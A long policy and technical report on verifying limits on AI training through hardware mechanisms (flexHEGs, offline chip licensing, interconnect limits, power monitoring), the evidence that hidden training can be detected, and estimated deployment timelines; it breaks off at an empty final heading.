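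A flexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is small, has a published design, and sits on the path that data and instructions take to the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an "interlock". Because everything passes through it, auditors can concentrate on this simple processor and treat the AI chip, whose design is a trade secret, as a black box. A foreign verifier would then depend less on the manufacturer. For further assurance, a device could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the result that at least two of them agree on.

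The enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the private key so the chip can no longer sign anything, and it can also permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate. Similar enclosures have protected small security processors for decades, but cooling an AI chip inside one is harder. Nvidia's B200, for example, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to escape through the enclosure.

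The example below shows how a check would work under Petrie and Aarne's method for counting FLOP across many chips. It uses small round numbers and a limit of 10 units of computation per model.

1. The operator turns chips A and B off and on again, which clears their memories. Each guarantee processor generates a new identity for its chip and sets that chip's count to zero.
2. The host computer sends chip A an instruction to multiply two grids of numbers. The instruction passes through A's guarantee processor, the chip carries it out, and the processor adds the operations to A's count. After many such instructions the count stands at 4.
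3. Chip A sends its result to chip B, with the log "A: 4" in front of the data. B has done 4 units of its own, so its log now reads "A: 4, B: 4".
4. B sends a combined result back. A has meanwhile reached 5. A's guarantee processor keeps the higher figure for each chip, so its log reads "A: 5, B: 4", a total of 9.
5. The next instruction would merge in a result from chip C, whose log reads "C: 3". The merged result would embody 12 units of computation, which is over the limit, so A's guarantee processor blocks the instruction unless the owner holds a licence for a larger run.

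If the owner has set the device only to report, the last instruction goes through and the signed log shows 12. Each chip needs its own entry because a single running total would count some work twice. In step 4, it would have added B's 8 units to A's 5 to get 13, when the chips had done only 9 between them.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log would be about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips, far less than the gigabytes the chips routinely exchange. But the count depends on controlling what enters the cluster, since the product of an earlier run could be brought in as ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could certify the data, or large amounts of unexplained data could be delayed. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, a developer who tried to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would need about two and a half years.

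Rules about the kind of training are much harder to check than rules about the amount. To check whether a run used reinforcement learning, for example, the guarantee processor would need a record of the operations and of how data moved between them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to this record. For 100,000 chips that is a gigabyte a second, and for a million chips the record would grow faster than a solid-state drive can write. The guarantee processors would have to split the analysis between them and recompute a random sample of results to confirm that the record was accurate. Petrie and Aarne think that automating these checks would be the most significant breakthrough for flexHEGs, but that it still requires a lot of research.

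### Who sets the rules on a flexHEG

The word "flexible" refers to the rules, which firmware updates can change. Under a treaty, the guarantee processor could require signatures from enough of the parties, say five states out of seven, before accepting an update. The device could also stop working if it went a few months without an update, so that owners would have to install new rules.

This gives a lot of power to whoever signs the updates. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggested in 2024 that chips could always fall back on a permanent baseline, such as permission to run in small clusters. The baseline would be hard to choose, because a more generous one would protect owners better but weaken the rules. Fixing a security flaw in the baseline would also require the owners' cooperation, because it is designed so that nobody can force a change.

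Dalrymple originally envisioned the flexHEG as a chip that enforced agreed rules by itself and reported nothing, so that no authority would need to know who owned it. By 2025 Petrie and colleagues had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. Many safety properties are too vague for a device to check automatically, and nobody could justify complete trust in hardware that had never been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations. Petrie and colleagues now treat a device that only verifies claims, and enforces nothing, as a serious alternative. It would be easier for states to accept, but it brings flexHEGs closer to Shavit's scheme and gives up some of the privacy that made the original attractive.

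### Offline licensing

Offline licensing does much less, so it may be much closer to use. A chip works for a fixed amount of time and then stops until its owner loads a new licence from a regulator. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed the idea, as did the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver.

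The licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The regulator signs it with a private key. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any already used. It then stores the number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and starts counting down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

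"Offline" means that the chip needs no connection to the regulator. The owner can apply for a licence by email and carry the file into a data centre with no outside network connection. An expiring licence is also more dependable than a remote off switch, because the owner controls every message that reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop. Blocking a licence would only make the chip shut down sooner.

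Petrie chose clock cycles over FLOP because the aim is to turn chips on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles. The firmware doesn't need to distinguish training from other work, which probably makes it simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. But this also means the regulator can't learn from a licence what the chip is doing. Licences help with monitoring only if the regulator makes renewal conditional on other evidence, such as receipts or an inspection.

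Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the main features the design needs, which are signed firmware, protection against returning to an older version, and some protected memory. It is less clear how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits for recording licences. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 50 unused bits and a five-year working life would need licences that lasted more than a month each. With fewer bits, each licence would have to last longer, so a chip could keep running for longer after a regulator decided to cut it off.

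The manufacturer would have to write and sign the firmware, and owners of chips already sold would have to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export applications. Manufacturers might cooperate if doing so let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they have commercial reasons not to refuse their own customers. CNAS sketched a more robust successor, in which a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip would block the chip from operating if its licence or firmware was out of date.

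### Limits on connections between chips

Another proposal is to let chips communicate at full speed within a small group, but only slowly, or not at all, with chips outside it. This would aim to prevent frontier training runs without restricting most users, who need far fewer connected chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes selling exported chips in such fixed sets and reducing the bandwidth of their links to prevent unauthorised training.

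Encryption is one way to enforce the limit. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the operator first declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then encrypts its chip's outgoing data and gives the key only to the approved recipients, so a chip outside the group could not read the data even if it received it. An external authority could approve each group, and would then learn how every cluster was arranged. Alternatively, each device could check recipients against a list stored on the device, which would reveal nothing to outsiders.

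The overhead depends on which traffic is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's ordinary connection to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring chips about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory about 11%. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and 5% where regulations demand it. On those figures, encrypting the links between chips looks affordable, but encrypting memory traffic does not.

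The H100 can already encrypt its ordinary connection, though this adds some delay, and Nvidia has indicated that the next generation might be able to encrypt the faster links. Many clusters use network switches that perform part of the calculation, and those switches would need their own guarantee processors to read the data. O'Gara and colleagues point out that developers arrange their networks in many different ways, so a mechanism built for one layout may not suit another. Encryption between chips also protects a developer's model from theft, so developers might want it anyway.

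A cap on cluster size makes large training runs very slow but does not prevent them. At the speed per chip assumed in the first section, 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider a maximum cluster size a good candidate for the permanent baseline on a flexHEG, since an owner whose licence had lapsed could still run small jobs but not train a frontier model.

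### Monitors outside the chip

The designs described so far all depend on features inside the chip or on the manufacturer's cooperation. A device outside the chip could cover older chips and chips from an uncooperative manufacturer. The simplest kind measures the electricity a chip draws. It has no access to the model or the data, and an owner would find it hard to falsify the reading without physically altering the equipment. The reading can show that a chip is busy, help identify the type of work, and provide a check on the chip's own reports.

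Other monitoring devices could go into the server. Petrie and Aarne suggest one that plugs into a spare expansion slot, from which it might read the chip's memory directly, or one that replaces the module that manages the server. Both would be fairly easy to install, but neither would be on the main data path, so the owner would have a better chance of feeding them false readings.

The network card does lie on that path, since it handles the traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster. It often contains a programmable processor and encryption hardware, and data-centre operators can replace it. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising place for an outside team to build a guarantee processor, because the team would not have to wait for a new AI chip. The team would still need the data-centre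 operator's cooperation, since a fault in the card would slow the whole cluster. The network devices in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan would occupy a similar position but only record the traffic.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Information revealed | Can it stop a run? | New silicon? | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed compute accounting | Amount of computation; optionally hashes of the data | No, it only reports | Not for the basic version | Software in development for existing hardware |
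| Flexible guarantees | As little as "within the limit" | Yes, or it can only report | Yes for the full version; parts could go into firmware or a network card | Detailed design and an early prototype |
| Offline licensing | Which chips need licences, plus whatever the regulator asks applicants | Yes, by letting the licence run out | Probably not for the H100 | Detailed firmware design |
| Limits on connections | How chips are grouped, or nothing | Yes, if the run needs a large cluster | Probably, for the fastest links | Design; some encryption in current chips |
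| Off-chip monitors | Power use or network traffic | Usually not; a network card could block traffic | Not in the AI chip | Prototype and laboratory tests |

Prototypes have so far tested parts of these designs. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described plans to build a flexHEG proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an undated essay on the forum LessWrong, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two charitable funders in November 2024, and a team demonstrated an early prototype that month. The essay also reports that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside effort to produce a working version for leading AI chips would cost $10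 million to $100 million.

The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in their 2025 report takes high-resolution power measurements, so it tests external measurement more than the interlock, the part that could block an instruction. Kimpson's 2026 experiment, which detected hidden training from a chip's supply current, is further evidence that electrical measurements carry useful information. Neither the prototype nor the experiment shows that a guarantee processor could keep up with the traffic of a frontier cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets of chips in parallel.

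### The case for tempering enthusiasm

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 survey by Sastry and colleagues, has cautioned against too much enthusiasm for on-chip mechanisms. The designers agree with the sceptics on many points in their own reports.

A chip has no access to the purpose of a calculation. If a model is searching a computer system for weaknesses, the guarantee processor cannot determine whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices can separate permitted from forbidden uses only where the computations differ. They also accept that this rests partly on a hope that researchers will learn enough about AI systems to define the differences. In the meantime, they would combine flexHEGs with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

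Coverage is another weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours flexHEGs as one layer of protection among several, notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. The designers reply that firmware updates and replacement parts could cover some of those chips, and that they are targeting only the largest training runs. They do not expect to reach every small cluster, and say that motivated groups will always find some unmonitored computing power.

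Perhaps the most awkward objection is that it's unclear when anyone would need a full flexHEG. If the major powers trusted each other reasonably well, simpler and less private methods would be enough, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs might then be unnecessary. If the powers didn't trust each other, they would need security and verification methods that don't exist yet, possibly before anyone could finish developing them. The designers reply that the research would be worth funding even if the full system were never built, because better hardware security also protects models from theft, and a few trustworthy machines would be enough for joint tests of a model's abilities.

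The simpler mechanisms are easier to defend because their advocates promise less. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that firmware features should supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that still work, and are not meant to achieve perfect security. A licensing scheme could meet that standard even if some owners bypassed it. A treaty between rivals would need much more reliable monitoring, because a single undetected training run might be what the treaty was meant to prevent. For that purpose, Heim's caution seems right on the evidence published so far.

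## What could monitoring verify about a training run, and what would it miss?

Whether monitoring could be reliable enough for a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. Confirming that 20,000 chips ran for a month is much easier than confirming that no document about nerve agents passed through them. O'Gara and colleagues sort the claims a chip could help prove into three classes. Compute accounting measures how much work the chips did. Workload classification distinguishes AI work from other work, and training a model from running a finished one. Detailed workload verification checks claims about the model itself, including its training data and the safety tests it has been through. The evidence generally gets weaker from the first class to the third.

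### From counting chips to testing models

The easiest claim to check is how many chips an owner used and for how long. Signed readings from the chips can show this, and an inspector can also count the chips in person. It is harder to check that the readings are complete. If an owner submits signed readings from 10,000 chips but leaves out another 5,000 used in the same run, the submitted readings are no evidence of the other 5,000. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat the layout of a cluster as something to verify separately, because a verifier can't tell whether any chips are missing from the total until it knows which ones were connected.

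Turning chip-hours into FLOP adds uncertainty, because a chip can be busy and still run far below its peak speed. Counters on the chip would give the best figure. But they would need monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity and a protected way to read the counters, and neither exists yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They studied the obvious alternative, an electricity meter that the owner cannot touch, and expressed its margin of error as a ratio:

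β = largest amount of hidden computation the meter cannot rule out ÷ the chips' declared capacity over the same period

On Nvidia A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter ruled out practically nothing. The energy used by one operation varies greatly with how the chip carries it out, so the same total energy use is compatible with very different amounts of work. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide computation from the meter, they achieved a β of at least 0.41. With the most help they considered, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions, the verifier could reduce β to 0.059.

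On a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the period, a developer could hide 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a fraction of 0.41) from a power meter alone, and 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (0.059) from a power meter combined with reruns. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between these amounts, so at a site of that size the combination might be good enough to enforce the threshold, but a power meter alone would not. The parties would also have to agree on which operations to count, because a meter responds to every operation the hardware performs, including repeated ones, whereas the usual formulas for training compute count only the operations that the algorithm requires.

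Several recent tests of whether monitoring can tell training from other work have had better results than sceptics expected. Before these tests appeared, the prospects looked doubtful. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could easily fool many methods that relied only on general measurements such as power draw. As late as April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

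Such tests can work because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing the text, since the model's weight changes must also be calculated. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looked for signs of this in readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, its classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Against the hardest disguised workloads, of kinds that were new to it, the classifier was right 43–87% of the time. These figures assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings.

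A sensor outside the chip avoids that assumption. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. They could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of recording. They have not tested the method on other hardware.

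Kimpson, whose experiment also used one H200, recorded the permitted work and had a detector flag anything that differed from it, rather than building a detector to recognize training. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the initial recording of permitted work is incomplete or corrupt, the detector can fail, sometimes without any sign that something is wrong.

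One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate a rate from. But if each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, the verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. It would have to look for patterns across many chips or measure the whole site at once.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests the second option. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulated power data, the paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but other kinds of work with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

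None of these tests took place on a working frontier cluster. They suggest that a verifier could probably recognise training at a site whose owner is not hiding it, and might be able to when the owner is. Even a classifier that recognised training perfectly would not show whether the training was permitted. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification a useful supplement but too coarse to establish compliance.

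To find out which data and methods an owner used, the verifier needs either a training transcript it can check or a signed certificate that ties the finished model to particular code and data. O'Gara and colleagues note that only some of the chips in a large run handle the raw data, so certificates from the others don't show what the data contained. Small violations are even harder to detect. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because processing a few forbidden documents takes very little computation. A ban on nerve-agent data would have to cover all of the training data.

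A model's test score is, in one respect, easier to authenticate than its training history. Some chips offer "confidential computing", a protected mode that lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without showing each other the data. A verifier could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the owner. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

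The score comes last in the order because it is meaningless unless the verifier knows that the model it tested is the one the run produced, and that the owner has no other model it should have tested. Even then, a score below the agreed limit does not show that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues call it an unsolved problem to write rules that would achieve their purpose.

### Four goals and six layers

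Baker and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and ask what would have to be true for a state to be in full compliance. They begin with one broad goal, which is to verify that all large-scale AI computing obeys the rules. ("Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.) They split it into uses that the owner has declared and uses that it has not, and then split each of those again. This produces four goals:

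- the owner has reported its declared uses accurately;
- those declared uses obey the rules;
- the declared clusters have no undeclared uses;
- no undeclared clusters exist.

If all four statements are true, no single large violation can happen, although several small ones could add up to a large one. The table shows the main methods Baker and colleagues propose for each goal.

| Goal | Features in the chip | Devices outside the chip | People |
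|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | Signed certificates of how a chip produced a model or an output | Records of network traffic; repeating parts of the work on trusted chips | Whistleblowers, staff interviews, intelligence |
| Obeying the rules | Tests in the chip's protected mode | The same tests on separate trusted chips | The same |
| No undeclared uses | Certificates that the owner cannot withhold | Records of network traffic; comparing power use with the declared work | The same |
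| No undeclared clusters | Chips that refuse forbidden work, but only after the verifier has found the places that make or hold chips | Tracking each chip from factory to destruction; locked servers | The same |

The on-chip column lists strong methods for the first three goals and almost none for the fourth, because chips in a hidden building don't send the verifier signed messages. A chip that refuses to do forbidden work would be useless to a violator even in a hidden building. But the verifier would first have to use inspectors, satellite images and intelligence to make sure that every fab was producing such chips and that no large stock of older ones remained.

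Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four goals. One uses features in the chip. Two use devices outside the chip, namely network taps and physical sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

Several layers of verification help because a violator can choose where to cheat. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a broken rule or an undeclared use at a known site, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster. An owner who knows this will build a hidden cluster, so even if better chips raised the 95% to 99%, the verifier's chance of catching the owner would still be 20%. Adding two more ways to find hidden clusters would help much more. Three independent methods, each with a 50% chance of finding a cluster, would together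 miss only one in eight.

The layers also fail for different reasons. Features in the chip give the closest view of its work, but their security record is poor. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Outside devices can be simpler and easier to secure, but they give only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it depends on someone being willing to talk.

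People can strengthen the technical layers too, because a state would need engineers to defeat the chip's security, and any of them might report the attempt. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that this protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

### Small runs and falling compute needs

All six layers are meant for very large projects. Exempting small ones protects universities and ordinary businesses from intrusion, but many new training methods come from small experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or with about 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed per chip assumed in the first section, eight H100s perform that many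 operations in under four days. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

One response is to lower the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a 2025 draft international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. The training limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, but still a thousand times the compute used in the experiments Scher describes. A threshold low enough to cover those experiments would probably also cover a large part of ordinary computing.

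Scher instead suggests watching researchers and their employers through interviews, whistleblower rewards and automated code reviews. He also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually have to test them at a scale a verifier is more likely to notice.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so models that once needed a training run above the threshold can later be trained below it. Nobody knows the rate with much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study estimating that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10, from individual estimates between 2 and 400, and describes its own method as "quite unreliable".

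The range matters a great deal for how long a threshold would last:

years until an ability fits below the threshold = log(compute it needs now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will fit below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, it will take two years, and at 60 times, about 13 months.

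The faster rates may overstate the progress available to developers who can only do small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

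A verifier could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring more owners under monitoring. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, and therefore favours restricting some AI research too. Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold can hold back an ability indefinitely. They would use monitoring to oversee the newest models, giving governments time to understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads.

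That aim is more modest, and it fits the figures better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. While that growth continues, the most capable models will still come from training runs that are hard to miss.

### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs have been easy to notice partly because they needed one large cluster, but that is becoming less true. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard et al., 2026) presents a method developed at Google for training one model at several separate sites. Each site works on its own for a while before combining its results with the others', so the connections between sites can be much slower. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method trained a model with 12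 billion weights across four regions of the United States, used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training would have needed, and produced a model as good as one trained at a single site. The model is small by current standards, but the experiment shows that the method works over ordinary internet links.

How much distributed training would complicate monitoring depends on who does it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their data centres from communities of volunteers who train a model together over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a company's 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw more than 800 megawatts on average, so a verifier could easily find them. The main difficulty would be combining the records from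 all twelve. Epoch AI also expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they resort to spreading a run across distant sites.

Volunteer projects are much harder to monitor, but also much smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that they were growing about 20-fold a year and that training at frontier scale was technically feasible. But it concluded that they were unlikely to gather enough computing power for a frontier training run this decade.

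The harder case is a state or company that divides a run among clusters too small to require monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to most weaken limits on cluster size and certificates of what a cluster was doing, because a verifier may no longer know which chips belong to a cluster. Licences and location checks would be less affected, since they apply to each chip separately.

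Barnett writes that governments could respond by capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a skilled adversary might evade the traffic checks. The first two measures would probably work better, but they would require monitoring many more owners. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory could still be effective if an owner divided the work among relatively small clusters of AI chips. Tracking AI chips would help much less if training on thousands of consumer devices ever became practical, but such a project would probably need so many people that whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work might still uncover it.

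### Computation after the main run

A model's abilities no longer depend only on its main training run. Developers improve it afterwards with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the finished model can often solve harder problems with more computing time per answer.

Workload classification depends on telling training apart from inference, and reinforcement learning mixes the two. The model spends part of the process attempting a task, which is the same kind of work as answering a customer's question, and part of it learning from the results. The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson did not include reinforcement learning among their training examples, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

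Compute accounting works better because it can count every operation that contributes to a model, as California's law requires, without classifying the operations. The draft agreement Rahman describes sets a separate limit for fine-tuning, at a tenth of the limit for the original training, which would help when one developer fine-tunes another's model. Both rules still require a way to link the later work to the right model.

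Extra computing time that a model uses to answer questions is harder to control, because a limit on training does not restrict it. Barnett suggests that governments may also have to monitor how models are used if this extra time makes them dangerous. But he notes that reaching a dangerous level this way might take a large cluster, which would already be monitored.

### Copies of a finished model

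Once training ends, the hardware that produced the model matters much less. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Even if an owner deleted every copy of a forbidden model in front of inspectors, the owner could not prove that no others existed.

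In principle, the verifier could widen coverage by monitoring every cluster able to run the model, or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult and would much rather prevent the training in the first place. Baker and colleagues raise the narrower possibility of keeping every copy of the weights encrypted, so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. The verifier might then be able to confirm that a model had stayed where it was supposed to be. The weights would have to be encrypted from the start of training, because later encryption wouldn't protect an unencrypted copy that someone had already taken.

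## How long would deployment take?

Monitoring has to be working before the training run it is meant to check, because a finished model is so easy to copy. Researchers would first have to find mechanisms that survive attack, and chip firms would have to design and manufacture chips that contain them. Those chips would then have to replace the ones already in use, and governments would have to agree on rules and find inspectors. Nobody has yet done this for a monitoring scheme, so the published timelines are specialists' guesses. They range from about a year for simple checks on exported chips to eight years or more for the hardware that a demanding treaty would need.

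### Published estimates

The January 2024 CNAS report, the usual starting point for research, estimated that hardening AI chips' existing security features would take 18 months to four years if the leading chip firms were closely involved. Most of the difficulty is in making the hardware tamper-evident or tamper-proof. According to Ansari, a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues called for more research on keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands.

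Separate figures for chip design and manufacture are scarcer. Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years to develop and test one new kind of chip, which could run finished models but not train them. Mass production would follow. A feature that missed one chip generation might also have to wait about two years for the next. Epoch AI's sales estimates have the H100 first selling in the third quarter of 2022 and its successor, the B200, in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia has recently started shipping Rubin, the generation after the B200.

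Ansari gives a further four years for replacing the chips in use, and credits that figure to CNAS. Together with CNAS's research estimate, the total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari rounds to "6 to 8+".

Some measures could start much sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar's 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists checks that could be in place within about a year, including site inspections, video tours of data centres, and closer scrutiny of who is buying and whether the stated purpose fits the buyer's business. These checks can help establish where a chip is and who holds it, but not what it has been used to train.

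The table puts these figures beside the main ones from Scher and Thiergart, whose report covers the widest range of mechanisms.

| Measure | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
| Checks on exported chips | About 1 year | Avellar, 2026 |
| Operating licences delivered by firmware | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
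| Secure processor added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Flexible guarantees (flexHEGs), main design | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security, including their spread | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Hardened security features, excluding their spread | 1.5–4 years | CNAS, January 2024 |
| Hardware for treaty verification, including its spread | 6–8 years or more | Ansari, April 2026 |

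### Why the estimates differ

For new chips, Scher and Thiergart estimate that research, manufacture and replacement would together take two to five years, while Ansari estimates six to eight or more. Much of the gap comes from their political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume a political effort on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and that finding thousands of people to do the work would be easy. They call these assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their numbers. CNAS thought that developing and deploying its mechanisms would take months at best and most likely years.

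Deployment time also depends on whether the change is to firmware or hardware. A firmware update can reach chips that are already running, so Scher and Thiergart's estimate for firmware licences starts at one year. A new circuit requires a new chip, and customers then have to buy enough of those chips.

The likely opponent matters at least as much, as estimates for location checks show. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Avellar lists this among measures feasible in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. Avellar considers the check worthwhile if it makes evading export controls more expensive. Scher and Thiergart are concerned with a state that might extract a chip's private key and fake its location, and they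 are unsure that current chips could withstand this. A regulator overseeing domestic companies can therefore rely on the shorter estimates more safely than a government negotiating with a rival can.

### Rules and inspectors

Inspections need no new technology, but they lack permission and institutions to carry them out. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if the owners let them in. Avellar reports that in July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, was struggling to carry out even its existing checks with a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration had requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar did not expect that to be enough. Private auditors could do some of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

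International institutions could take much longer. The nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build, and Ansari cites a proposal for a similar regime for AI chips whose author accepts that its institutions might also need years or decades. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful that a crisis could speed up cooperation. They point to the relatively quick cooperation between nuclear rivals after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and to that which followed the 2001 attacks.

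However, a crisis would not make chip factories work much faster, which is a reason to start on the hardware before there is an agreement. CNAS suggests that governments could require the security features in new chips and leave them unused until they were needed. Negotiation and manufacture could then overlap, which would shorten the total time. Buyers would have to accept dormant controls without knowing how governments might use them, and foreign buyers may be hard to persuade.

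### Are the mechanisms a treaty needs the least mature?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Its main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

Ansari's ratings support this only in part. The taxonomy names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification, and four still require research: on-chip counting of operations, proofs of training, flexible guarantees, and off-switches built into the chip. The other two are data-centre inspections, which could happen today, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment, some of which governments already impose. Chip registries and power monitoring also score highly for a treaty, and Ansari rates registries as near-term and coarse power monitoring as deployable now.

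The finding holds for evidence of what a chip has trained, but much less for evidence of where chips are. Two states could use the tools they have to begin verifying a limit on the number of chips at known sites, but they could not yet verify a limit on FLOP per model to the standard that rivals would probably demand.

It's also debatable whether a treaty needs off-switches at all. As Ansari acknowledges, the IAEA cannot shut down a reactor remotely, yet it still verifies compliance. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. Ansari took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and chip firms or intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress. The hardware may therefore be somewhat further along than the taxonomy suggests, though probably not by enough to change the overall picture.

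### Is the window closing?

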